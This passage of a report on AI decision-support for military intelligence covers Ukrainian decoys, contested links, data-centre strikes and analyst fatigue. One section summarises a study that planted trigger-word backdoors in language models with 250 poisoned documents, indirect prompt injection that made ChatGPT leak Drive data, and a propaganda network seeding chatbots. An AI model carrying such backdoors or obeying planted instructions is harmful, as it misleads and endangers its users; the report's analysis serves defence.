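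### The record from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides many examples of deception but few statistics on it. *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (Rivero, 2024) reports that defenders used mannequins in a trench line south of Kharkiv in the early weeks of the war. Ukraine later built dummies of more valuable targets, including HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher.

*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian decoys copy the visual, thermal and radar signatures of real equipment, and that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than Ukraine had received. Successful decoys would produce this kind of impossible total. But Russia also had propaganda reasons to exaggerate, and several units may have claimed the same launcher, so the excess doesn't show how many decoys Russia hit.

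Decoys may change an enemy's behaviour as well as waste its missiles. In a 2022 report in the Press Herald, an analyst named Barros said decoys could lead the Russians to move ammunition depots and command posts further from the front, which would make it harder for them to mass artillery fire.

An article for the Modern War Institute on Ukraine's dummy Patriot air-defence batteries describes Russians discovering a decoy only after they have fired on it. Russian state media celebrate a strike on a Patriot and post the video. The next day a Patriot intercepts a missile in the same area, and Russian bloggers look again and notice an unusual generator and interceptors that seem to be made of wood. The article presents this as a scene rather than a dated incident, so it is better treated as an illustration. Similar decoys could help protect American air defences from Iranian attacks, according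 to a Modern War Institute report described by Stars and Stripes (2026).

According to Ryan and Singer, Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people who must decide which drones to shoot down.

Ukrainian forces used false signals in an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, and the loudspeakers played recorded Ukrainian voices to suggest that soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked from an unexpected direction, with drones overhead, and the Ukrainians took a Russian trench. The direction of the attack and the unmanned vehicles were also surprises, so nobody can tell how much the recordings contributed.

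The largest case is Ukraine's 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine moved many troops into the neighbouring Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, and spread false stories about why they were there. These troops later carried out the attack. Ukraine also encouraged both the Russians and Ukraine's allies to believe that it could no longer mount a large offensive. The troops were real, so more pictures of them would only have confirmed their presence. Russia misjudged their purpose, which a test of object detection does not cover.

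Both sides have adapted. Ryan and Singer report that a decoy now needs matching heat, radio transmissions and vehicle tracks to work. A Ukrainian officer who had commanded a tank brigade for four years told them that the Russians have become very good at deception and that last year's methods have stopped working. Testing a system against last year's decoys may therefore produce a reassuring result that is already out of date.

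Ryan and Singer made several research visits with the support of Ukraine's armed forces, and the U.S. European Command partly funded their study, so the Ukrainian view is better represented than the Russian one. A more serious gap is that public accounts seldom give the number of decoys in an area or the shares that the enemy attacked and recognised as decoys. Without these figures, nobody can replace the 400 decoys and the 80% in the calculation with values from a real front.

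### Poisoned data and synthetic evidence

A small amount of material can poison a language model, at least in an experiment. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* summarises a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put documents containing a trigger word into the models' training data, and the models learned to produce gibberish whenever the word appeared, a hidden response that engineers call a backdoor. Only 250 documents were needed, which challenged the assumption that larger models require more poisoned documents.

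Commercial language models learn partly from public web pages, which an enemy can write. The Pentagon already offers such models to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil.

However, gibberish is easy to notice. An enemy would prefer a plausible error, such as a summary that leaves out one brigade, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to make that kind of error. ExecutiveGov also states that the method works on a model "of any size", which no finite set of experiments can prove.

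An attacker can also plant instructions in a document or image that the model will read after training. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model mistakes the planted instructions for its user's. In one experiment, researchers used it to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. Intelligence staffs may give their models captured documents, intercepted messages and social media posts, any of which an enemy could have written to manipulate the model.

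Repetition alone may be enough to mislead an AI system. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda, according to a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. A citation proves that the chatbot retrieved the material, but not that a reader was misled. But software that counts sources could treat ten websites with one owner as ten confirmations, when they should count as one at most.

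The same problem may soon affect pictures. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025), an intelligence consultant, warns that AI agents could fill the internet with convincing false material, including satellite images of deployments that never happened. He wants the military to filter out the fakes with software and to have soldiers and academics on the ground write structured reports for its AI systems. His article gives reason to take the threat seriously, but he doesn't test how often software or analysts can recognise such fakes, so it can't support an estimate of the threat's size.

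His argument for using people on the ground follows from the two-sensor calculation, since a flood of false web pages is unlikely to fool someone standing at the bridge. But human sources can also be used to deceive. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies passed false information to Germany through double agents whom the Germans believed were their own.

Fakes can also undermine real evidence. Early in the war, Russia circulated a deepfake (an AI-made imitation video) of President Zelensky surrendering. Ryan and Singer cite a warning about the "liar's dividend", the benefit people caught on camera gain from being able to claim the recording is fake. An analyst who has been fooled by one fake may reject the next genuine video, just as someone may dismiss a correct alert after three false ones.

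Armed forces still have good reason to combine public data with their own, because a system can often find more when it has more to search. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the additional data also makes the system more exposed. Some errors occur without enemy involvement, as when a false AI-assisted report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### Does AI favour the deceiver?

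Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, both serving U.S. Army officers, argue in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a battlefield full of sensors creates opportunities for deception. An army may no longer be able to hide its forces, but it can still influence what the enemy thinks those forces are for. People trust information that fits their expectations, so a deceiver can supply accurate data that leads the enemy to the wrong conclusion.

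They expect AI to create more openings for deception. It recognises patterns well but struggles when something outside its training data changes the meaning of a situation. A flood of false signals could make an AI system ineffective or cause its users to stop trusting it.

Their main modern example is Operation Fortitude South, the deception before Normandy. The Allies could not conceal nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England. They knew the Germans expected a landing near Calais, and they encouraged that belief with false radio traffic, dummy headquarters, double agents and the appointment of General Patton to command an army that did not exist. When the landings began, Germany held its reserves near Calais for a second invasion that never came.

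Fortitude is strong evidence that many agreeing sources can mislead a competent staff if one planner controls enough of them. It is weaker evidence about AI, which the Germans did not have. Askew and Salinas also selected a famous success, which cannot show how often deceptions fail.

A more specific argument for the deceiver is that it has better data. An army knows exactly where its own forces are and how they look, so it can use AI to work out what an observer would conclude from each possible disguise. The observer has to build a model from incomplete data, some of it false. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary that first appeared in War on the Rocks, suggests that deception could be the most important military use of AI.

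However, the deceiver also lacks information. He seldom knows which sensors the enemy has, what data the enemy's model was trained on, or whether the enemy believed the last deception. The CIA's maxims list accurate feedback as improving the chance of success, but an enemy who has seen through a deception has good reason to hide that he has.

Others argue that deception is becoming harder. At the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that American commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. More recently, some analysts have claimed that drones and satellites have made the battlefield transparent, a view that Small Wars Journal (2025) describes and disputes. Some even call large-scale manoeuvre impossible, and the lack of movement in much of the Ukraine war seems to support this.

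The practical case for this side is that a large deception has to stay consistent for weeks. Dummy units need radio traffic, supplies and tracks, and false stories have to match satellite images. The deceiver can get any of these wrong, and software that compares sources quickly can detect the mistake before the commander acts on the deception. The decline of plain decoys in Ukraine is good evidence for this because it suggests that observers now check more than one signature.

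Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023 is not evidence that sensors or AI could have uncovered a well-kept plan. The Russians knew well in advance where the main attack would come and placed their forces accordingly. But according to the account that Ryan and Singer quote, they knew because of leaked secret documents, public statements by Ukraine and its partners, and Russian access to Ukrainian communications.

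Ukraine's Kursk offensive and Operation Spiderweb show that surprise is still possible against a state with satellites and many drones. In Spiderweb, in 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to destroy about a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft, according to *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025). Public accounts do not establish what part, if any, AI played in Russia's mistakes, so these operations do not show that AI made surprise easier.

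The cases are easier to reconcile if we distinguish false objects from false purposes. More sensors and faster cross-checks make it harder to pass off a wooden launcher as a real one, but they offer much less protection when the troops are real and the enemy has a convincing false explanation for them. Another Modern War Institute article similarly argues that in large-scale combat operations, forces are increasingly hard to hide but their purpose can still be concealed.

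A language model might make the second problem worse if it drafts the most familiar explanation and presents it fluently. It might also help by listing other explanations that tired staff have stopped considering. The same software could do either, depending on what the staff ask it to do.

The Atlantic Council's more moderate *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that interference has greater consequences once an alliance depends on AI to see and decide. That seems right for decoys and false reports, which are far older than software, but one successful trick can now affect every headquarters that shares the same model and database.

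### Testing battlefield AI against an attacker

Much of this dispute concerns how AI would perform against a determined opponent, and few experiments have tested that outside a laboratory. As early as 2014, researchers showed that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its answer. Later work extended this to physical attacks, in which an attacker alters or adds something in the real scene so that an image-recognition model misses or mislabels an object. According to the *SABER* page of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, these attacks usually took place in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield.

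Researchers who tested attacks on AI often had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An enemy would normally have neither, so laboratory success rates may exaggerate the danger. They may also understate it, because an enemy could combine a physical disguise with jamming and a cyberattack, whereas most academic studies look at one method and one part of the system.

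DARPA is trying to find out through SABER, a 24-month programme that is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out the programme's design. The Pentagon has an established sequence for testing systems against cyberattack, but Bastian, the programme's manager, found no equivalent for AI. The Pentagon also lacked suitable test grounds and guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

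The plan has two nine-month exercises, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, a self-driving ground vehicle must cross terrain to reach a goal while the red team tries to mislead its perception. The main measure is the vehicle's average speed. In the second, a drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the measure is how often it succeeds. Both exercises compare performance with and without an attack.

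The programme's central score, however, measures the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, measured on a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. A higher R means the red team does more damage, works faster or spends less. DARPA wants R to exceed the first experiment's result by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

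Suppose the three weights are equal, an attack halves the vehicle's speed, and time and cost are also at 0.5. R is then 2. If the red team later prepares the same attack in less time, so that T falls to 0.2, R rises by 25% to 2.5, although the vehicle performs no worse than before. An army that wants to know whether a system is safe to use should therefore ask for P itself and a description of the attack.

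SABER also leaves out much of what an intelligence staff uses. Its systems are vehicles and drones, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models in favour of AI that classifies sensor data. The results could help someone test a detection model, but they will not show whether planted reports can distort a language model's summary or whether an analyst would notice.

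The companies involved have only recently begun work. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract, and BidPulsar, a government contract listing site, shows one for about $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results appear to be public yet, and on that schedule the full findings are unlikely before 2028. Ukrainian commanders told Ryan and Singer that drone operations in Ukraine change every two to three weeks.

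## Contested communications: when data arrive late, in part or not at all

An enemy can also attack the links that carry evidence rather than the evidence itself. An AI decision-support system needs those links to receive data and often to reach the distant computers that run its larger models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the shared knowledge base to update in near real time, but when a unit loses its connection, its part of the knowledge base stops updating.

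Jamming drowns out a radio signal with stronger noise. Video from a jammed drone may arrive only in part or not at all, while the drone's last reported position stays on the map. Losing a satellite service affects all its users at once, including units far from any jammer. A cyber attack can slow or shut down a server, or block one database while the rest keep working. A strike on a data centre can destroy both computing power and stored records.

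An army also cuts its own links to survive. Each part of a dispersed headquarters has less capacity to receive data and misses whatever is sent while it is moving or silent.

### Three failures

The easiest failure to handle is a complete loss of output, when the screen is blank or the software shows a connection error. The staff know what they have lost and can turn to radio, telephones and paper maps. They will be slower, and people may die as a result, but the software will not have misled them.

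Staff need to use more judgement when output is delayed. For example, a target nomination that usually takes two minutes might take twenty. If the display shows the delay, staff can decide whether the information is still worth using. It will still be accurate about the location of a bridge, but a rocket launcher may have moved in that time.

In the third failure, the output looks normal but rests on missing or stale data. The map has its usual symbols and the summary is as fluent as yesterday's. A language model that receives 28 of the usual 40 reports will still write a complete-looking paragraph. This failure can happen without enemy action. In one recent operation, an analyst's note never reached the targeting database. It is the most dangerous of the three failures because the staff have no reason to slow down, check or switch to another method. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander,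 told Air Force Times that the picture people believe and the real one can "drift apart in minutes".

The two-sensor example shows how large the error can be. After the first sensor flags an object, the probability that it is a launcher is 28%, or odds of 19 to 49. If a working radar then examines the object and does not flag it, the odds fall by a factor of 19 and become 1 to 49, or 2%. If the radar's link is down, the absence of a flag carries no information and the probability should stay at 28%. Software that stores both cases as "not flagged" would show the analyst 2% even when no radar result had arrived, and the object would drop to the bottom of the list.

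Lost feeds can also make part of a front look quiet. If feeds covering a fifth of the front stop reporting, new sightings of enemy vehicles fall by roughly a fifth, and a staff could mistake the drop for a withdrawal.

### How far a vehicle can go

A vehicle moving at 20 km/h covers 5 km in 15 minutes, so 15 minutes after a drone last detected it, it could be anywhere within a 5 km radius, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 3 minutes, the radius is 1 km and the area is about 3 square kilometres. Making the delay five times as long makes the area 25 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the delay.

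A larger search area also produces more false detections. At Maven's reported rate of ten per square kilometre, a model would produce about 30 in the smaller circle and nearly 800 in the larger one.

A fifteen-minute delay can build up without any major breakdown. An image might take four minutes to cross a congested link, wait five in the queue for a remote model and then wait another six before an analyst opens it. Each delay could be acceptable when tested separately.

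Now suppose a jammed link delays the sighting by 12 minutes, and the system timestamps it only on arrival. An analyst who opens it three minutes later sees nothing on her screen to suggest a problem, so she thinks the sighting is three minutes old and searches 3 square kilometres. If the vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle it could have reached in 15 minutes, there is a 4% chance that it is in the area she searches.

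The full circle is a worst case. If the vehicle has to stay on one straight road, the stretch to search grows only from 2 km to 10 km. Many launchers spend most of the day parked under nets, so their last known position may still be the best guess. The calculation gives the farthest the vehicle could have moved, and an analyst needs to know the enemy's habits to narrow the search.

### Making the gaps visible

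In this example, a bad time stamp led to the wrong search area. A system should record when a sensor observed something, and keep that time separate from when the report arrived and when someone last edited it. A summary should show the age of its oldest important source, because a paragraph written a minute ago can rely on a sighting from last night.

Staff also need a list of silent feeds. Each sensor has to send a regular signal even when it has seen nothing, so that staff can tell "nothing there" from "nothing received". The map can then shade the areas that no working sensor covers. In a language model's summary, a line such as "28 of 40 expected reports, latest at 03:10" would similarly show that data are missing. When many feeds are silent, people may stop reading the list, so the feeds that affect the current decision should come first.

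Confidence that an object is still where it was seen should fall as the sighting ages. Suppose that half of the enemy launchers remaining at their positions leave every 20 minutes. If a model correctly assigns a 90% probability that an object in an image is a launcher, the chance that a launcher is still there is 45% after 20 minutes, about 23% after 40 and about 11% after an hour. Confidence in what the object is should not fall, because the image has not changed. If a display merges the two into one score, users cannot tell why the score fell.

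This remedy requires someone to estimate how quickly each type of target moves, and the estimate will be wrong if the enemy changes his habits. A fading symbol can also lead a tired staff to forget a launcher that has only moved to the next wood. A circle that grows over time is safer, because it keeps the launcher on the map and shows how uncertain its position is.

### Jamming and outages in Ukraine

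The war in Ukraine provides the fullest public record of how lost links affect an army, although nearly all of it concerns drones and communications rather than analysis software. The evidence on jamming is mostly descriptive. Air Force Times reports that analysts have documented Ukrainian units having to adapt after Russian electronic warfare disrupted their communications, with junior leaders making serious decisions on incomplete information, but it gives no figures for how often this happened.

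Both armies came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly because it resists jamming. The Insider's *No connection* calls it a key element in finding, identifying and striking targets, because it carries live drone video to the people directing fire. Starlink reduced the danger from jammers but left many units dependent on one company's network.

On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours because of a fault in SpaceX's own software, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). Ukrainian drone units kept working with much less information, delaying some missions and flying others without video. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said his units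 used strike drones for reconnaissance.

Russian forces lost Starlink on 4 or 5 February 2026, when SpaceX disconnected terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone operator said Russian artillery, mortar and drone attacks fell sharply that day, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tak rosyjscy żołnierze narzekali na wyłączenie Starlinków*. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week.

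The loss of Starlink may not fully explain those 200 square kilometres. Intercepted Russian complaints appear to mention the messaging service Telegram as well as Starlink, so units may have had trouble with both around the same time. Ukraine also chose where to attack. The effect may have been brief. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that Russian units depended mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that by 9 February a Ukrainian adviser said Russia was sending substitute terminals to the front in large numbers.

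In October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing contact when they flew faster than about 160 km/h. One crew on a night reconnaissance flight blamed the weather, because its ordinary Starlink terminal still worked. It found out only in the morning that other Starshield terminals had failed too, according to *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The crew warned other units in time to save some drones, but units elsewhere lost drones worth millions of dollars. A shared list of lost feeds might have revealed the pattern within minutes.

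Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 24 October that Starlink connections worked again at over 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability*. Ukrainian units say the speed cap returned on 10 November over Russian-occupied areas. In Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, pilots say the limit is unpredictable. A drone sometimes reaches 200 km/h and sometimes loses its link at low speed. Pilots often need more drones to hit the same target. One alternative is to relay radio signals from drone to drone, but the video often arrives with a significant lag.

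The cause of the limits is disputed. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that, according to President Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem, an explanation he did not believe. For an evaluator, the cause matters less than the fact that a link can pass every simple test and still fail for one kind of user, in one area and above one speed.

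None of the Ukrainian sources reports how many missions were attempted and completed before and after an outage. Their evidence also favors failures that people notice and report, such as blank screens and falling drones. A headquarters that spent an hour acting on an old map may never find out, so the shortage of reported cases of the third failure doesn't show that it is rare.

### Strikes on data centres in the Iran war

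On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and another in Bahrain was damaged when a drone landed nearby. The company said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline, and storage, database and computing services failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

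A zone is a group of one or more data centres, and customers spread their work over several zones so that one fire or power cut cannot stop everything. The strikes damaged several zones at once. ABNA24's *Amazon Web Services Says Iran Strikes Destroyed Cloud Facilities* relays a later status update in which the company said that this exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand" and that the Bahrain facility and one Emirati zone were beyond recovery. ABNA24 is an Iranian agency, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* also reports that some customers' data are permanently lost.

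A spare zone helps much less if one attack can reach both zones, as with two sensors that one decoy can fool. If each zone independently has a 1% chance of failing by accident in a given month, both will fail in the same month only about once in 10,000 months. But an enemy with enough drones can hit both on the same morning.

The strikes' effect on American military work is unknown. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the U.S. military runs some of its workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the attackers chose the Bahrain site to learn its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The American campaign continued, but that is little evidence that the strikes had no effect, because no outside source has said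 which sites the campaign's software used.

The case shows that an enemy much weaker than a peer can destroy large commercial computing sites. Attackers can also target more than the building that houses the servers. One expert Kahn quotes says that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can take a whole data centre offline.

### The U.S. Army's trials of a new network

The Army is testing a network called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which it wants for large-scale combat operations. Its four layers are applications, data, infrastructure (including computers and storage) and transport, which moves information between users. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the fiscal year 2026 funding request at about $3.3 billion.

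The 4th Infantry Division began a series of field exercises called Ivy Sting in the second half of 2025. The system ran entirely on computers near the troops in the first exercise, and both there and in the cloud in the second, according to *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) by Anduril, the main contractor for this version. The fourth exercise, in early 2026, lasted more than two weeks and included overcoming jammers, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026).

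After five exercises, Anduril (2026) described a resilient network that shares data in real time "even under degraded conditions". Army testers also found the transport layer resilient and effective at the event in January and February 2026, but noted that it was "not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to GAO. They left for later events the question of how the data layer and the cloud work together when links are denied or intermittent, which is the most important test for a system that depends on shared data.

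Larger trials followed. The whole division took part in exercise Ivy Mass in May 2026. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Scaling Up NGC2 Work At Division-Level Ivy Mass Exercise* includes a photograph of soldiers and a contractor preparing for a degraded-communications exercise on 8 May. In July the division faced a dedicated opposing force and desert heat in a trial at Fort Irwin, California. About 8,900 people took part, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told AFCEA.

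On 29 July the U.S. Army declared the system ready to spread across the force. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized". The Army says the network shortens the time from finding a target to striking it, but its announcement gives no figures for that time, for how long links were down, or for how old the data were when commanders used them. GAO's August 2026 report gives none either. The trials are good evidence that a division can operate the network in the field, but they do not yet show how many decisions went wrong when it was cut, or whether anyone noticed.

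After earlier trials of related equipment, the Army recommended stronger, waterproof kits because the commercial ones did not work well enough in mud, mountains and dense forest.

### Central models and models near the front

A central model runs in a large data centre. It can be bigger than a local one, it can draw on every unit's reports, and its engineers can update it for everyone at once. A unit that loses its link loses access to the model and any help it gave in searching the shared records. The unit's screens may still show the model's last answers, which gradually go out of date.

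A local model is small enough to run on a computer in a vehicle or a tent. When the unit is cut off, the model keeps working with data from the unit's own drones and radios, but it stops receiving other units' reports, software updates and corrections from analysts elsewhere. In Ukraine in 2022, overnight retraining raised Maven's scores, but a unit without a link would have kept the old model.

The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes "hub" vehicles that carry computers and run applications locally when links fail. Other vehicles connect to these hubs, so the group can work without reaching a distant data centre, but it depends on a hub that an enemy can destroy.

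Local computing also lets separated units develop different pictures of the war. Suppose two brigades lose contact with each other. At 10:00 the first sees a launcher burning, and at 10:05 it records the launcher as destroyed. At 10:20 the second records the same launcher as active, based on a photograph taken at 09:40. If the software keeps the latest entry when the link returns, it will list the burnt launcher as active. Sorting by the time of observation avoids this error, provided that the brigades' clocks agree.

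Counting launchers is harder, because two brigades may report the same ones. If one lists 12 and the other lists 9, the total could be anything from 12 to 21. The software has to match the launchers by type and position, but after 15 minutes a moving launcher could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square kilometres. When several launchers' circles overlap, no rule can match them reliably.

A merged database can also count one sighting twice. Say the first brigade sends a sighting to the second just before the link fails. The second brigade includes it in its own assessment, which the first later receives and takes as confirmation. Treating the two reports as independent raises the probability of a launcher from 28% to 88%, although both come from one sensor's sighting. To prevent this, every assessment has to record the original observations behind it. The software can then merge observations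 automatically and show people the conflicts it can't resolve.

In June 2026 the U.S. Army announced a common data layer for both of its test divisions, with tools from Anduril, Palantir and Raft to connect local computers with the cloud. A shared format makes it easier to merge data, but the software still needs a rule for handling conflicting reports from two brigades. Evaluators should ask what that rule is and test it with reports they know conflict.

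### Does local AI make a cut-off unit more capable?

The case for local AI is strong. A cut-off battalion loses access to the division's analysts and central model, and has few people of its own to watch drone video. Even a mediocre local model can flag the footage to check first. Running the model locally also reduces radio traffic, which gives the enemy fewer signals to detect.

We can test the argument on a hypothetical battalion whose drones have photographed 1,000 objects, including 20 launchers. Its staff have time to open 100 pictures. They open flagged pictures first and recognise every launcher they see.

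| What the battalion has | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Launchers found in 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the central model | 95% | 95% | 68 | about 19 |
| Local model | 80% | 90% | 114 | about 14 |
| Local model, out of date | 40% | 80% | 204 | about 4 |
| No model | – | – | – | 2 |

The local model is clearly worse than the central one, but the staff find about seven times as many launchers with it as without any model.

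The advantage mostly disappears when the model is out of date, such as after snow has fallen or the enemy has brought new equipment. The staff then find about four of the 20 launchers. If they believe the model has searched everything, they may be in more danger than a staff who found two and know they have searched very little. While the link is down, nobody outside can warn them that the model has stopped working well, so they need to check some unflagged pictures themselves.

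The argument is also weaker for tasks that depend on data from outside the battalion. A local model can find a vehicle in the battalion's own video, but it cannot detect that a bridge 30 km away fell an hour ago. A local language model may still draft a confident assessment based on the bridge being intact. The battalion's copy of the list of sites it must not strike also goes out of date, and higher headquarters cannot catch a mistake before the battalion fires.

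Local AI seems most useful to a cut-off unit for searching what its own sensors have just seen, and least reliable for describing the wider war. The Army's first Ivy Sting exercise showed that the software can run without the cloud, but did not measure how much it helps a cut-off unit. To measure that fairly, researchers would need to give local AI to only some of a group of similar units, cut every unit's links without warning, and count the correct and incorrect decisions each unit made before the links returned.

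## Fatigue: how tired analysts and commanders use machine advice

A headquarters in a large war works day and night for weeks, so the people who check its software's output are often short of sleep. Fatigue harms some mental abilities much more than others, and its effect on how people use machine advice is hard to predict. In one experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours followed a wrong recommendation less often than people who had slept.

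### What sleep loss does to attention, memory and judgement

Fatigue has several causes. Staying awake all night causes acute sleep loss, and sleeping five or six hours a night for a month builds up a sleep debt. Because of the body clock, people also perform worst at night, particularly between 02:00 and 06:00. Even a well-rested person's attention can decline during a single shift spent watching for something that rarely appears.

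A night without sleep most impairs sustained attention, the ability to keep watching and respond quickly. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, sleep loss lengthened the average reaction time from 286 to 316 milliseconds, an effect size of 0.45. Effect size is the average change divided by a measure of how much scores vary, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Scores on a test of working memory, the ability to hold a few facts in mind and use them, did not change significantly. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* also found the largest loss in simple attention, and this loss did not vary between morning and afternoon on the day after a sleepless night.

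A series of short nights seems to do similar damage to one long period awake. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* compared the two, and both harmed sustained attention more than working memory.

Learning new material is more vulnerable to sleep loss. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. The effect size is 0.62 when people lose sleep before learning and 0.28 when they lose it afterwards. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who learns after losing sleep will score below about 73% of rested people. This matters at a shift change, when an analyst who slept badly has to learn what happened overnight.

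Analysts also have to give up a first judgement when new reports contradict it. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment on this. The researchers recruited 26 healthy adults and kept 13 of them awake for 62 hours, according to *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making crisis* reports that the sleepless group could not use feedback effectively, however much they wanted to choose correctly. The sample was small and the sleep loss extreme, but the same failure would be dangerous in an analyst who identifies a rocket battery at midnight and receives a contradictory report at four.

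Sleep debt is probably the more common condition in a long war, but the evidence on it is weaker. According to *Sleep and PTSD in the Military Forces*, soldiers of an American brigade in Iraq slept 5.8 to 6.5 hours a night. Navy personnel in Afghanistan averaged 5.9 hours and said they needed 6.8. Those who slept less were more likely to report an accident or an error that affected the mission, although difficult missions could have caused both the short sleep and the errors.

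Most experiments are too short to be conclusive. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* reviews studies of restricted sleep, including six of military personnel. Nine of the reviewed studies measured performance after only one day of restricted sleep, and none went beyond six days.

### Soldiers and headquarters staff without sleep

Useful mental work, defined as speed multiplied by accuracy, falls by 25% for every 24 hours awake, according to Belenky, Penetar and colleagues (1994) in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*. Tired people usually stay accurate by slowing down, so an analyst who can set her own pace may make few extra mistakes but get through far fewer pictures. If the task is complex, unfamiliar or urgent, performance can collapse suddenly.

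Belenky and colleagues describe a simulation in which five-person artillery teams from the 82nd Airborne Division worked for 36 hours, plotting targets and calculating how to aim the guns. Their calculations stayed accurate throughout, so a test that scored only those would have found no effect of fatigue. But after about 24 hours the teams stopped updating their map, which they needed to check that a target was not a hospital, school or church. When the researchers called for fire on a hospital, the teams questioned the request early in the simulation but later fired without hesitation.

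A Canadian experiment came closer to the work of an intelligence staff. In *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* (Angus and Heslegrave, 1985), 12 students acted as headquarters duty officers for 54 hours without sleep. They read and filed messages from a simulated conflict and moved pins on a map. Their mood and performance fell further than in earlier, less demanding studies, probably in part because people who face only occasional tests can save their energy for them. However, this compares separate studies, and the students had only one day of training.

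AI decision-support systems mainly serve battalion and brigade headquarters, whose senior staff may be the most tired people in a formation. In 14-day exercises at the Army's National Training Center, squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while battalion and brigade personnel slept little more than four. The junior soldiers improved as the exercises went on. By the end, the senior ones could still respond to others but had difficulty understanding their situation. Some commanders told the researchers that a four-hour nap in the command post had not helped, perhaps because the noise kept disturbing their sleep without fully waking them.

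Fatigue may also have contributed to a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. After more than 48 hours with only brief sleep, American crews destroyed two armoured vehicles from their own platoon. The occupants escaped unhurt. Belenky, who interviewed the soldiers involved, concluded that the crews could still aim but no longer knew which way was forward. A night battle among burning vehicles could confuse rested crews too, so the incident does not prove that sleep loss caused the mistake.

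### Three predictions and two experiments

One possible effect of fatigue is that people may check machine advice less and accept more of its errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that users of imperfect medical software are least likely to catch its errors when it is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people sought an aid's help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. That study did not test fatigue, but tiredness could make ordinary tasks feel difficult.

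Tired people might lack the energy to judge when to trust a recommendation, so they may ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice. A more hopeful prediction is that the aid protects performance by doing the tasks that fatigue harms most.

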